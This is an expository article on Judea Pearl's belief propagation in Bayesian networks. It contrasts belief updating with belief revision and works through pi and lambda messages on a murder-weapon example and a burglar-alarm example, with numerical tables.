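# Pearl's belief propagation as a way of updating beliefs without accepting them

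## Degrees of belief, accepted beliefs and Bayesian networks

Belief propagation is a method for calculating probabilities in a network of linked statements. When evidence arrives about one statement, the method updates the probabilities of all the others, and each node needs only the numbers from its immediate neighbours. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s while trying to model how people reason from uncertain information. Programs for medical diagnosis and for decoding noisy transmissions have since used it.

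Pearl's belief propagation raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis without making it simply true or false. Pearl called this belief updating and distinguished it from belief revision, in which a reasoner commits to a set of hypotheses and later replaces it with another if necessary.

### Changing a degree of belief

A degree of belief is a probability between 0 and 1 that a reasoner assigns to a statement. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a degree of belief of 0.8 in rain and, if their beliefs are consistent, 0.2 in no rain.

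The standard rule for changing degrees of belief is conditionalization. A reasoner who learns E and nothing else replaces P(H), the old degree of belief in a hypothesis H, with P(H given E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the rule into three steps, which are easiest to follow with numbers. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a drug test comes out positive for 95% of users and 10% of non-users. Joe, picked at random, tests positive.

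Before the test there were four possibilities: Joe is a heroin user who will test positive (0.0285), a user who will test negative (0.0015), a nonuser who will test positive (0.097) or a nonuser who will test negative (0.873). The positive result is incompatible with the two in which he tests negative, so the reasoner sets their probabilities to zero. The other two probabilities add up to 0.1255, so the reasoner divides each by 0.1255 to make them sum to 1, which keeps the ratio between them the same. The new degree of belief that Joe uses heroin is 0.0285 / 0.1255, or about 0.227.

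Bayes' rule reaches the same number with less bookkeeping if probabilities are turned into odds. The odds of H are P(H) divided by P(not H), and the rule is

O(H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)] × O(H).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. For Joe it is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. The prior odds are 3 to 97, so the new odds are 28.5 to 97, which again gives a probability of 0.227. Even after a positive result on a fairly good test, Joe is much more likely to be a nonuser than a user, because there were so many nonusers to begin with.

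If Joe took a second test and it also came out positive, multiplying by 9.5 again, which gives about 0.74, would be right only if the two tests err independently. If some cough medicine sets off the test in nonusers, it will probably do so twice, and the second result adds much less than the first. Pearl's main account of the method, *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), makes the general point that the result of one update can serve as the starting point for the next only when the items of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Much of the machinery described below keeps track of when that condition holds.

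### Accepting instead

People mostly do not talk, or seem to think, in numbers like 0.227. Instead, they accept statements, treating them as true in further reasoning but sometimes withdrawing them later. In an example from *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (Pearl, 1987), John decides to have a bowl of cereal, finds the cupboard empty, and works out that Mary must have finished the cereal at breakfast. He had reached for the cupboard without hesitating because he accepted that the cereal was there. He then replaced that belief with the belief that Mary had finished it, which he now holds just as firmly.

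A second John, who keeps probabilities, might start the morning with illustrative values of 0.90 that there is cereal, 0.08 that Mary has finished it and 0.02 that somebody has moved the box. When he sees the empty cupboard, the first probability drops to zero and conditionalization scales the other two up to 0.8 and 0.2. He does not conclude that Mary finished the cereal. He thinks it four times as likely as somebody having moved the box, the same ratio as before he opened the cupboard. If it turns out that Mary had toast, he lowers one probability and raises the other, whereas the first John has to take back a conclusion and whatever he has since built on it.

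Logicians have worked out in detail how accepted beliefs change. The model they most often start from, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. A change can add a sentence (expansion), remove one (contraction), or add one while removing whatever would contradict it (revision). The model doesn't assign degrees of belief to the sentences, although some versions rank them by how reluctantly the person would give them up.

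Pearl's main reason for holding beliefs in this cruder form is that it saves effort when mistakes do little harm. If John is wrong about the cereal, he has wasted a few steps, and it would be silly to recall Mary's breakfast and calculate the chances before every walk across the kitchen. Acceptance also makes decisions easier. Darwiche's textbook *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* gives the example of catching a bird worth $40. One method costs $30 and always works. The other costs $10, always catches a bird that cannot fly and catches a flying one a quarter of the time. Someone who accepts that the bird flies simply pays the $30, but someone with a degree of belief p that it flies has to work out that the expensive method nets $10 and the cheap one $30 − $30p on average, so the expensive one is better only when p is above two thirds.

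The extra arithmetic lets the reasoner revise p. In Darwiche's example, a reasoner who is 99% sure that a bird is normal learns that it has a wounded wing and lowers p to, say, 20%, without having to retract an assumption. Darwiche notes that a degree of belief can be seen as a bigger commitment than an assumption, since it is much more precise, or as a smaller one, since it never implies that the statement is true. Only the second consideration matters for the pitfalls Pearl worried about. Many philosophers who work with degrees of belief go further and treat acceptance as a side issue, and Richard Jeffrey argued for doing without it. The lottery case raises the harder question of whether any rule can tell a reasoner when to accept a statement.

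Belief updating, then, changes the degrees of belief in a network's statements when evidence arrives, without accepting any hypothesis. Belief revision changes which statements a reasoner accepts, and Pearl described its result as the "categorical acceptance" of a set of hypotheses that together best explain the evidence. (Logicians often use "updating" for something else, namely a change of beliefs because the world itself has changed; Pearl's sense has no such restriction.)

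### Too many numbers

In the 1970s most researchers in artificial intelligence would have thought the second John hopeless as a design for a program. One complaint was that nobody knew where the numbers would come from. Another was the size of the problem. The obvious way to represent how n yes/no statements bear on each other is to store a probability for every combination of answers. This table, the joint distribution, has 2 to the power n entries, so ten statements need 1,024 and thirty need over a billion. Darwiche mentions medical applications with hundreds of variables, for which no computer could ever hold the table. Even with the table, finding the probability of a single statement would require adding up half the entries.

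Pearl took human performance as a hint that this was the wrong starting point. People can quickly estimate how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a given complication, but they struggle to estimate the probability that a dozen things are all true. They can also easily say whether one thing is relevant to another, even when they would not give a number. Nilsson writes in *Questions and Answers*, an essay in a volume honouring Pearl, that Pearl reasoned that since people manage so fast, the computational difficulty could not be fundamental, and the right simplifying assumptions ought to remove it.

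Pearl settled on assumptions about which variables do not directly affect which others. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is a variable. Arrows run into a variable from its parents, the variables that influence it directly, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. Pearl's standard illustration has six variables, with arrows from x1 to x2, x3 and x4; from x2 to x4 and x5; from x3 to x5; and from x5 to x6.

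Any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable is conditioned on all those before it in some order. That is an identity of probability theory, and by itself it saves nothing. The saving comes from the claim that the parents screen a variable off from its other predecessors, so that everything else can drop out of the condition. For the six variables this leaves (the bar reads "given")

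P(x1, …, x6) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · P(x3 | x1) · P(x4 | x1, x2) · P(x5 | x2, x3) · P(x6 | x5).

If the variables are yes/no, each combination of the parents' values needs only one number, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes".

| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed without the graph | Numbers needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | x1 | 2 | 2 |
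| x3 | x1 | 4 | 2 |
| x4 | x1, x2 | 8 | 4 |
| x5 | x2, x3 | 16 | 4 |
| x6 | x5 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | | 63 | 15 |

As variables are added, the full joint probability table can grow much faster than the Bayesian network. In *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, Charniak's (1991) tutorial for AI researchers, a five-variable network needs 10 numbers, while the full table needs 31. When a copy is joined to it, making ten variables, the network needs 21 numbers and the table needs 1,023.

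A second benefit of a network is that its probabilities are always consistent with each other. Suppose an expert offers P(a given b) = 0.7, P(b given a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5. Each looks plausible alone, but Charniak points out that together they imply that P(a) is above 1. In a network, one can fill in each table separately, and as long as each table is valid on its own, their product is a valid joint distribution.

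If the graph leaves out a needed arrow, the answers will be wrong however carefully the numbers were chosen. The order in which variables are added affects how many arrows the graph needs. Pearl imagines n coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. Adding the coins first gives a graph with only n arrows, all into the detector, but adding the detector first connects every variable to every other. People seem to avoid this problem by drawing arrows from causes to effects, and Pearl suspected that this shared habit is why they tend to agree about what depends directly on what. Even then, a variable with k parents needs a table with 2^k rows unless its entries follow a simple pattern. One such pattern is the "noisy OR", in which each cause is likely to produce the effect by itself, and which takes only about k numbers.

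### What bears on what

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once a reasoner knows the third, learning one of the two does not change the degree of belief in the other. A reader can tell from how the arrows meet in the graph which variables are independent, and when. Charniak's five variables, which are about his own household, show all three ways arrows can meet.

If his family is out, the dog is probably in the yard, and if the dog is in the yard, he will probably hear barking. The arrows meet head-to-tail at the node for the dog. Learning that the family is out raises the probability that he hears barking, unless one already knows where the dog is.

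The family also tends to leave an outside light on when it goes out. The family being out is a common cause of the light being on and the dog being in the yard, so the arrows meet tail-to-tail at that node. The light being on is a reason to expect the dog in the yard only until Charniak knows whether his family is home.

The dog may also be outside because she has bowel trouble. Two arrows now meet head-to-head at the dog, which reverses the pattern. Bowel trouble and the family's absence are independent as long as nobody has evidence about whether the dog is out. Once Charniak knows that she is out, they become dependent, and learning that the family is at home makes bowel trouble somewhat more likely. Hearing a bark also makes them dependent, but more weakly, since it is only evidence that she is out.

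Pearl's rule for longer paths combines these cases. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path has a head-to-tail or tail-to-tail meeting at one of them, or a head-to-head meeting where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in the set. When every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set. In the six-variable graph, x2 and x3 are independent given x1. They remain so if the reasoner also knows x4, because the path that x4 opens is still blocked at x1. Learning x6 instead removes the independence, since x6 is a descendant of x5, where the arrows from x2 and x3 meet. These independences hold whatever numbers are in the tables, even if the numbers are guesses.

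### How evidence gets in

Charniak comes home, sees that the light is on and does not hear the dog. The light suggests that his family is out, but the silence suggests that they are in. A reasoner with a list of accepted statements would need some policy for such a conflict. In the network, one sets the two observed variables to their values and conditionalizes, which raises the probability that the family is out from 0.15 to 0.5. Pearl calls an observation that settles a variable's value with certainty "specific evidence". Updating resembles acceptance only for such evidence, because the values it excludes get probability zero, which later rescaling cannot raise.

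Often an observation does not settle the value of a variable. In Pearl's example, a fingerprint examiner compares a print on a murder weapon with those of three suspects and reports a judgment instead of a measurement. The report gives one likelihood for each suspect, (0.80, 0.60, 0.50). Pearl calls this virtual evidence, which assigns a likelihood to each possible value of a variable without fixing the value.

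The figures in the list make sense as likelihoods, that is, as how probable the examiner's report would be if the print were the first suspect's, the second's or the third's. Pearl describes the examiner as 80% sure that the print belongs to the first suspect, 60% sure of the second and 50% sure of the third, but these cannot be the probabilities that each suspect left the print, since only one of them did and the figures add up to 1.9. Likelihoods need not sum to 1, so the examiner can compare each suspect's prints with the weapon separately. Only the ratios matter, so (0.40, 0.30, 0.25) would have exactly the same effect.

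In the graph, the report becomes an extra node with an arrow from the variable it concerns. The reasoner conditionalizes on having received the report, which is certain, while who left the print stays uncertain. Specific evidence can be written in the same format. An observation establishing that the first suspect left the print would be the list (1, 0, 0).

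## The murder weapon: how evidence travels along a chain

The fingerprint examiner's list is evidence about who last held the weapon, but a court wants to know who killed with it. Pearl assumes that one of the three suspects is the killer. Let A be the killer, B the last person to hold the weapon, and C the laboratory's finding. The arrows run A → B → C because the killer's identity affects the finding only through who last held the weapon.

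The investigators reason in the opposite direction, from the print to the killer, and many expert systems of the time similarly had rules that went from symptom to disease. Pearl pointed the arrows from cause to effect because the probabilities in that direction are more stable. How often a laboratory gets a certain reading from a certain person's print depends only on the laboratory, but the probability that this person left the print, given the reading, also depends on how many other people have prints of that type.

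Based on the testimony so far, the three suspects have probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) of being the killer. The last person to hold the weapon was the killer with probability 0.8, and each of the other two suspects with probability 0.1. The examiner's list is (0.80, 0.60, 0.50). There are only nine combinations of killer and last holder, so anyone can work out the right answer on paper and check the method against it.

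### Pi and lambda

Consider a tree, which is a network where every node except one, the root, has exactly one parent. (Nodes with several parents come in with the burglar alarm.) For any node B, the link from its parent splits the evidence in two. Call the evidence at B or below it D−, and all the rest D+. Bayes' rule gives, for each value b of B,

P(b | D+, D−) = α · P(D− | b, D+) · P(b | D+),

where α is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Every path between the two bodies of evidence runs through B. Once b is fixed, D+ therefore has no further bearing on D−, and the middle factor shrinks to P(D− | b). Pearl named the two factors that remain:

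π(b) = P(b | D+) and λ(b) = P(D− | b), so BEL(b) = α · π(b) · λ(b).

BEL is the node's current degree of belief given all the evidence so far. Pi is the support from above, a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Lambda is the support from below, a list of likelihoods like the examiner's, which need not add up to 1. The formula is the odds rule from the drug test, with lists instead of a single ratio and pi in place of the prior. Only the root needs a prior supplied by someone.

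Each node gets its pi and lambda from its neighbours. The lambda message from a child B to its parent A is

λ_B(a) = Σ P(b | a) · λ(b), summing over the values of B.

For each possible killer a, this averages the likelihoods of the possible holders, weighting each by that holder's probability if a is the killer. If A has several children, their evidence is independent once a is fixed, so A multiplies their messages entry by entry to get its own λ(a).

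In the other direction, A sends B the pi message

π_B(a) = α · π(a) · (the lambda messages from all of A's children except B),

and B turns it into its own pi with the same table, π(b) = Σ P(b | a) · π_B(a), this time summing over the values of A.

The procedure needs starting values at the edges of the tree, where there is no neighbour to supply a message. The root's pi is its prior. A node with nothing below it and no observation has a lambda of (1, 1, 1), which multiplies everything by 1 and so changes nothing. An observed variable's lambda is 1 at the observed value and 0 elsewhere. Virtual evidence, such as the examiner's report, enters as a lambda message to the variable it concerns.

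### The laboratory report

Before the report arrives, all the lambdas are (1, 1, 1), and belief about the holder is just the prediction from the testimony:

- suspect 1: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66
- suspect 2: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17
- suspect 3: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

The report then sets λ(B) to (0.80, 0.60, 0.50). Multiplying by π(B) gives (0.528, 0.102, 0.085), and dividing by the sum, 0.715, gives BEL(B) = (0.738, 0.143, 0.119). Suspect 1 was already the most likely to have held the weapon last, and is now slightly more likely.

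B next computes its lambda message to A:

- suspect 1: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75
- suspect 2: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.61
- suspect 3: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54

The entries in the list have moved closer together on the way up the chain. The examiner's figures favour suspect 1 over suspect 2 by 4 to 3, but as evidence about the killing they favour him only by 75 to 61, because the killer may not have been the last to touch the weapon. The list would pass up unchanged if the killer always held the weapon last. If all three suspects were equally likely to have held it last whoever the killer was, the three entries would be equal and the print would give no evidence about who the killer was.

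At the root, multiplying (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) by the prior (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) entry by entry gives (0.600, 0.061, 0.054). The sum is again 0.715, and dividing by this sum gives BEL(A) = (0.839, 0.085, 0.076). In the version of the algorithm taught in Yu's *Bayesian Networks* (2010), the messages stay unscaled, and a sum like 0.715 is the probability of the evidence. Here, 0.715 would be that probability only if the examiner's entries were the actual probabilities of getting this report, and not just numbers in the right ratio.

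If a second laboratory examined the print, we would multiply its list by the first one, entry by entry. Pearl's illustration starts from a different pi for the holder, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and the first report alone gives a belief of (0.676, 0.254, 0.070). The second laboratory reports (0.30, 0.50, 0.90), so the combined list is (0.24, 0.30, 0.45) and belief about the holder becomes (0.516, 0.323, 0.161). As with Joe's two drug tests, this is right only if the laboratories err independently. If both had worked from the same smudged photograph, the photograph would need its own node.

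### The alibi

Suspect 1 now produces a strong alibi, which Pearl puts at odds of 1 to 10. He enters it as virtual evidence on A with the list (0.10, 1, 1), so the alibi is ten times as probable if suspect 1 is innocent as it is if he is guilty. (It does not mean that the probability of his guilt is now 1 in 11. That would be a verdict on all the evidence together, and this list covers only the alibi.)

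Node A now has two lambda messages, one from the holder and one from the alibi. Their product is (0.075, 0.61, 0.54). Multiplying by the prior gives (0.060, 0.061, 0.054), which adds up to 0.175, so

BEL(A) = (0.343, 0.349, 0.309).

The man who was almost certainly the killer is now a shade less likely than suspect 2.

The news also has to travel down to B. The pi message leaves out B's own lambda and combines the prior with the alibi only, which gives (0.08, 0.10, 0.10). Through the table this becomes (0.084, 0.098, 0.098), or (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) after scaling. B multiplies by the examiner's list, which it still has, and gets (0.0672, 0.0588, 0.0490) before scaling, so

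BEL(B) = (0.384, 0.336, 0.280).

The alibi has nothing to do with fingerprints, but it has roughly halved the probability that suspect 1 left them. Pearl sends updates down to nodes like B because they show which further observations would be most informative and help the program explain its conclusions. Here, the update reopens the question of who held the weapon, which had looked nearly settled.

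Pearl's 1986 paper prints different figures. It gives (0.404, 0.333, 0.263) for the killer after the alibi, which comes from multiplying (0.075, 0.61, 0.54) by the belief after the laboratory report, (0.84, 0.085, 0.076), instead of the prior, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Both of the multiplied vectors already include the holder's message, so the calculation counts the laboratory report twice. The printed figures for the holder, (0.423, 0.326, 0.251), are also off. The paper correctly works out a pi of (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) for B but uses (0.334, 0.343, 0.317) in the next line. *Bayesian Inference III*, a set of University of Arizona lecture slides on the same case, has the right values apart from a last digit.

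Each cell below covers one of the nine combinations of killer and holder. Its value is the product of the prior for the killer, the probability of that holder given that killer, the examiner's figure for the holder, and the alibi's figure for the killer. The top left cell, for example, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.80 × 0.10.

| | Suspect 1 held it last | Suspect 2 held it last | Suspect 3 held it last | Total |
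|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect 1 is the killer | 0.0512 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.0600 |
| Suspect 2 is the killer | 0.0080 | 0.0480 | 0.0050 | 0.0610 |
| Suspect 3 is the killer | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0400 | 0.0540 |
| Total | 0.0672 | 0.0588 | 0.0490 | 0.1750 |

Dividing the row totals by 0.175 gives (0.343, 0.349, 0.309), and dividing the column totals gives (0.384, 0.336, 0.280). The messages produced the same totals without the table.

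### Counting the same evidence twice

Belief propagation is designed to prevent this slip. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, traces the work to the late 1970s and to models of reading, in which a reader's expectations about meaning and the marks on the page each affect how the reader interprets the other. He first published the method in 1982, in a four-page conference paper, *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. There he described the danger of an "infinite updating loop", in which a stronger belief in a hypothesis raises the expectation of its evidence, which in turn raises belief in the hypothesis.

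The murder case shows how bad this could get. Suppose each node kept only its current belief and treated every message as new evidence. The holder node passes the laboratory report up, and the killer node raises the probability that suspect 1 is the killer to 0.839. It passes this belief down, the holder node revises its own belief and sends a message back, and the killer node multiplies by (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) again, which raises the probability to 0.871. Counting the same weak fingerprint report repeatedly raises it to 0.898 after the third round, 0.980 after the tenth and 0.998 after the twentieth.

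Keeping pi and lambda apart stops this. The lambda message from B to A depends only on evidence at B or below, and the pi message from A to B depends only on evidence elsewhere. Neither message is used to compute the other, so nothing B sends can come back to it. Ghahramani and Rasmussen's Cambridge lecture *Graphical Models* reduces this to the rule that a node should never return to a neighbour any part of what that neighbour sent.

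For the same reason, we can't update B simply by averaging its table over A's current belief, a formula Pearl identifies with Jeffrey's rule. A's belief already includes B's contribution.

Pearl also had a more everyday example of the same idea, which Yudkowsky retells in *Fake Causality*. Soldiers standing in a line want to know how many of them there are. If each asks a neighbour how many soldiers he can see and adds the answer to his own count, he counts some men twice, including himself. They do better to pass along two running counts, one of the soldiers in front and one of the soldiers behind, but not the total. The third man in a line of seven hears "two" from the front and "four" from the back, adds one for himself, and gets seven.

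In the 1982 version, each parent sends all its children the same list, its full current belief, and each child divides out its own last message. After the alibi, A's belief is proportional to (0.060, 0.061, 0.054). Dividing by B's message (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) gives (0.08, 0.10, 0.10), the same pi message as before. This saves the parent some work, but the child has to divide by the message the parent actually used, so the parent acknowledges each message it takes in. The division also fails if the child's message contains a zero.

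People may count the same evidence more than once. In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) gave 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy volunteers a task about a fisherman and two lakes. The sizes of two baskets showed which lake he preferred. Participants then saw the proportions of red and black fish in each lake and marked on a scale how sure they were that a red fish had come from one lake or the other. By Bayes' rule, they should add the log odds from the baskets to the log odds from the fish. Many patients' answers moved further than the evidence warranted, as if they had counted it more than once, and a model that included this repeated counting fitted both groups better than two models without it. Patients over-counted the evidence from the fish more than volunteers did, and those with more severe symptoms, such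 as hallucinations and delusions, over-counted it more.

The rival models could not produce such overreaction, so the comparison doesn't quite separate counting evidence twice from plain overconfidence. Better evidence for double counting is that the weight people gave to the fish depended on the baskets, which should not happen when pieces of evidence are independent. Jardri and colleagues note that basket size was only a rough guide to the fisherman's preference. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits or autism*, a later study using the same task, also found that the reverberating models fitted best across its whole sample, but the amount of reverberation was unrelated to autistic traits.

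### Storage, order and time

In the early 1980s, many researchers doubted that probabilities could spread through a network by local messages, partly because the numbers on the links seemed to go out of date. In the murder case, the table gives suspect 1 a probability of 0.8 of being the last holder if he is the killer. After the laboratory report, the correct figure is 0.0512 / 0.0600, or 0.853. A program that stored only current beliefs would have to update this table and every other table in the network each time new evidence arrived. If the program stores pi and lambda separately, the 0.8 can stay in the table because lambda already includes the report's effect.

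Each node in a tree therefore needs little memory. For a variable with n values and m children, Pearl counts n² + mn + 2n numbers: the table on the link to its parent, one lambda message per child, and its own pi and lambda. An update takes 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications. With three values and two children, that makes 21 numbers and 30 multiplications. A tree of a hundred such nodes needs about 2,100 numbers, while the full joint distribution would have 3¹⁰⁰ entries, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷.

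The nodes may also update in any order, and may do so when a neighbour's message changes, at regular intervals, on request or at random. In the murder case, if the alibi comes first, suspect 1's probability of being the killer falls from 0.8 to 0.286. The laboratory report then raises it to 0.343, the same result as before, because the product of the lists does not depend on their order. Until all the messages have arrived, though, some beliefs are out of date. If the laboratory report comes first, then after the alibi reaches A but before the pi message reaches B, the network gives suspect 1 a probability of 0.343 of being the killer but still 0.738 of being the last holder.

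The time a tree takes to catch up with new evidence follows from the separation of the two messages. Since a lambda message depends only on lambdas from below, the lambdas are right at the bottom first, then one level up, and so on to the root. The root's belief is then right, and correct pi messages can go down level by level. Pearl's 1982 proof is an induction of this kind. A change in the evidence crosses each link at most once in each direction and stops at the end of a branch. If all the nodes work at once, the tree settles in a time proportional to its longest path, which depends on the tree's shape as well as its size. A chain of 1,023 nodes has a longest path of 1,022 links, while a balanced tree of 1,023 nodes, in which each node above the bottom has two children, has a longest path of 18. The idea was not new for chains, and Murphy's textbook presents belief propagation as an extension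 to trees of the forwards-backwards algorithm, a standard method for chains.

### An investigator who makes up his mind

After the laboratory report, suspect 1 was at 0.839. Suppose that an investigator then accepts that suspect 1 is the killer and changes the belief in the network to (1, 0, 0). The holder's figures become (0.853, 0.080, 0.067). When the alibi arrives, its list (0.10, 1, 1) turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.10, 0, 0), which scales back up to (1, 0, 0). The alibi doesn't change the beliefs about the killer or the holder, and ten more like it wouldn't either, because zero times any likelihood is zero. With a watertight alibi, (0, 1, 1), all three entries become zero and cannot be scaled to sum to 1, so the procedure fails just when the investigator needs to drop suspect 1.

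Once an investigator raises a probability to exactly 1, later evidence can't lower it, but even a probability of 0.9999 can come back down. At 0.9999 the odds are 9,999 to 1. Each alibi of this strength divides the odds by ten, so four of them make the odds about even.

This is not quite fair to acceptance, since a person can withdraw an accepted statement. The investigator could act on suspect 1's guilt by ordering a search of only that suspect's flat, then drop the conclusion on hearing the alibi. If he has kept the prior and the examiner's list, he can return to (0.343, 0.349, 0.309). If he has kept only the conclusion, he knows that it may be wrong but not what to put in its place. Accepting a statement in order to act on it does little harm, so long as he also keeps the probabilities.

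Some zeros are legitimate. In *Pearl's Algorithm further Explained*, Lucas describes a small network in which one variable has a 0.3 probability of being true, and a certain effect cannot occur if it is true. When the effect does occur, the lambda message contains a zero, and the variable's probability drops permanently from 0.3 to 0. This is correct if the table is right, but a mistake if the effect is only very rare when the variable is true.

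Pearl's murder case also contains a zero of this kind. It assumes that one of the three suspects is the killer, so their probabilities add up to 1 and everyone else has probability zero. Even if all three had watertight alibis, nothing in the network could raise the probability of a fourth person. Adding a fourth value, "someone else", to the killer variable with a small prior fixes this. If that prior is 0.01, three alibis as strong as suspect 1's would raise the probability of "someone else" to about 0.09, enough for the investigators to start looking for other suspects.

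## The burglar alarm: two possible causes of one effect

In the murder case every node had at most one parent, but many effects have several possible causes. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) extended the messages to cover such effects. In its example, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes at work because she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he gets ready to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. He now has less reason to fear a burglary, although the report doesn't mention his house. Kim and Pearl wrote that the earthquake "explains away" the alarm, and the term is now used whenever learning that one cause of an observed effect is present lowers belief in another.

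A tree could represent Holmes's problem only by merging the two causes into one variable with the values "burglary", "earthquake" and "neither". Those values exclude each other, so news of an earthquake would lower the probability of a burglary to zero, even if nobody had heard an alarm. But both can happen on the same day. Pearl made the same point about medical diagnosis, where evidence for one disease makes the others less likely, yet a patient may have two at once. Burglary and earthquake therefore need separate nodes, each with an arrow to the alarm.

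### The message rules with two parents

Let B be burglary, E earthquake and A the alarm. The rules below require a singly connected network, which has at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the arrows. Each parent sends the alarm a pi message, as in the murder case, and the alarm combines the two using a table with an entry for every combination of its parents' values:

π(a) = Σ P(a | b, e) · π_A(b) · π_A(e), summing over the values of B and E.

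Multiplying the two pi messages is correct only if burglary and earthquake are independent given the evidence included in those messages. The single-path condition guarantees this because the only path between burglary and earthquake runs through the alarm, and neither message includes evidence from the alarm or below it.

The alarm then works out its own belief, BEL(a) = α · π(a) · λ(a), and its pi messages to any children exactly as in a tree. Its lambda message to a parent does change. The alarm sends B

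λ_A(b) = Σ π_A(e) · [Σ P(a | b, e) · λ(a)],

where the inner sum runs over the values of A and the outer one over the values of E. The inner sum gives the likelihood of the evidence at or below the alarm for one particular pair of b and e. The outer sum averages those likelihoods over the earthquake, using the earthquake's current probabilities as weights. The message to the burglary node therefore depends on what the alarm has received from the earthquake node. It leaves out what the burglary node sent, so the alarm still returns none of a neighbour's own evidence to it.

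The equation also shows when evidence about the earthquake does not affect belief in a burglary. If there is no evidence at the alarm or below it, λ(a) is 1 whether the alarm is ringing or not. The inner sum is then P(ringing | b, e) + P(silent | b, e), which is 1 for any b and e. The outer sum adds up the earthquake's probabilities, so it is also 1. The burglary node therefore receives (1, 1), which leaves its belief unchanged whatever the earthquake node sent. Before the neighbour's call, Holmes could have read any amount of seismic data without changing his degree of belief in a burglary. Kim and Pearl were pleased with this result, since otherwise a hypothesis could gain support without anyone observing any of its effects.

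### Filling in the table

The alarm's table must include a probability of ringing for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake. Holmes can estimate how often a burglar sets off the alarm, but he's unlikely to have any experience of burglaries during earthquakes. With the noisy-OR model, he can calculate the table from a separate judgment about each cause. Each cause that is present has its own chance of triggering the alarm, and the alarm stays silent only if all of them fail. The model can also include a leak, which is the chance that something not in the model sets off the alarm.

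P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − leak) · Π (1 − v), multiplying over the causes that are present,

where v is the probability that a cause triggers the alarm by itself. Suppose that a burglary does so with probability 0.95 and an earthquake with probability 0.30, and that the leak is 0.001. If both happen, the alarm stays silent with probability 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so it rings with probability 0.965.

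Kim and Pearl used an early version of this idea. They treated "alarm" as a summary of two more detailed states, "alarm caused by burglar" and "alarm caused by earthquake", and the alarm is silent only if neither holds. With ten possible causes, a full table has 1,024 rows, while the noisy-OR needs ten trigger probabilities and one leak probability. The noisy-OR assumes that no cause changes another's ability to trigger the alarm. An earthquake that knocked out the power and disabled the alarm would violate this assumption.

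Now give burglary and earthquake a prior of 0.01 each.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Prior of the combination | P(alarm) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.0001 | 0.9650 | 0.000097 |
| yes | no | 0.0099 | 0.9501 | 0.009405 |
| no | yes | 0.0099 | 0.3007 | 0.002977 |
| no | no | 0.9801 | 0.0010 | 0.000980 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.013459 |

If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is the sum of the first two products divided by the total, or 0.706. If Holmes also learns that there was an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability falls to 0.000097 / 0.003073, or 0.031.

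The messages give the same answers. When the alarm rings, λ(a) is (1, 0), and the message to the burglary node is

- burglary: 0.01 × 0.9650 + 0.99 × 0.9501 = 0.950
- no burglary: 0.01 × 0.3007 + 0.99 × 0.0010 = 0.0040

The alarm is about 238 times as probable with a burglary as without one, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into 2.4 to 1. Once Holmes has confirmed the earthquake, the earthquake node's pi message changes from (0.01, 0.99) to (1, 0). The alarm node then sends the burglary node the message (0.965, 0.301), which means the alarm is now only 3.2 times as probable with a burglary as without one.

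| What Holmes knows | Lambda message to burglary (yes, no) | Ratio | BEL(burglary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.010 |
| earthquake only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.010 |
| alarm rang | (0.950, 0.0040) | 238 | 0.706 |
| alarm rang, earthquake | (0.965, 0.301) | 3.2 | 0.031 |
| alarm rang, no earthquake | (0.950, 0.0010) | 950 | 0.906 |
| alarm stayed silent | (0.050, 0.996) | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

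The belief in a burglary doesn't fall all the way back to 0.010, because an earthquake sets off this alarm only 30% of the time and a burglary would make the ringing more likely. If earthquakes always set it off, the ratio would be 1 and the ringing would be no evidence of a burglary.

In the last row, it makes no difference whether there was an earthquake. Under the noisy-OR, the probability of silence is a product with one factor for each cause, so the earthquake's factor cancels from the ratio. Evidence about a common effect usually makes its causes dependent, but here they remain independent when the reasoner is certain the effect is absent.

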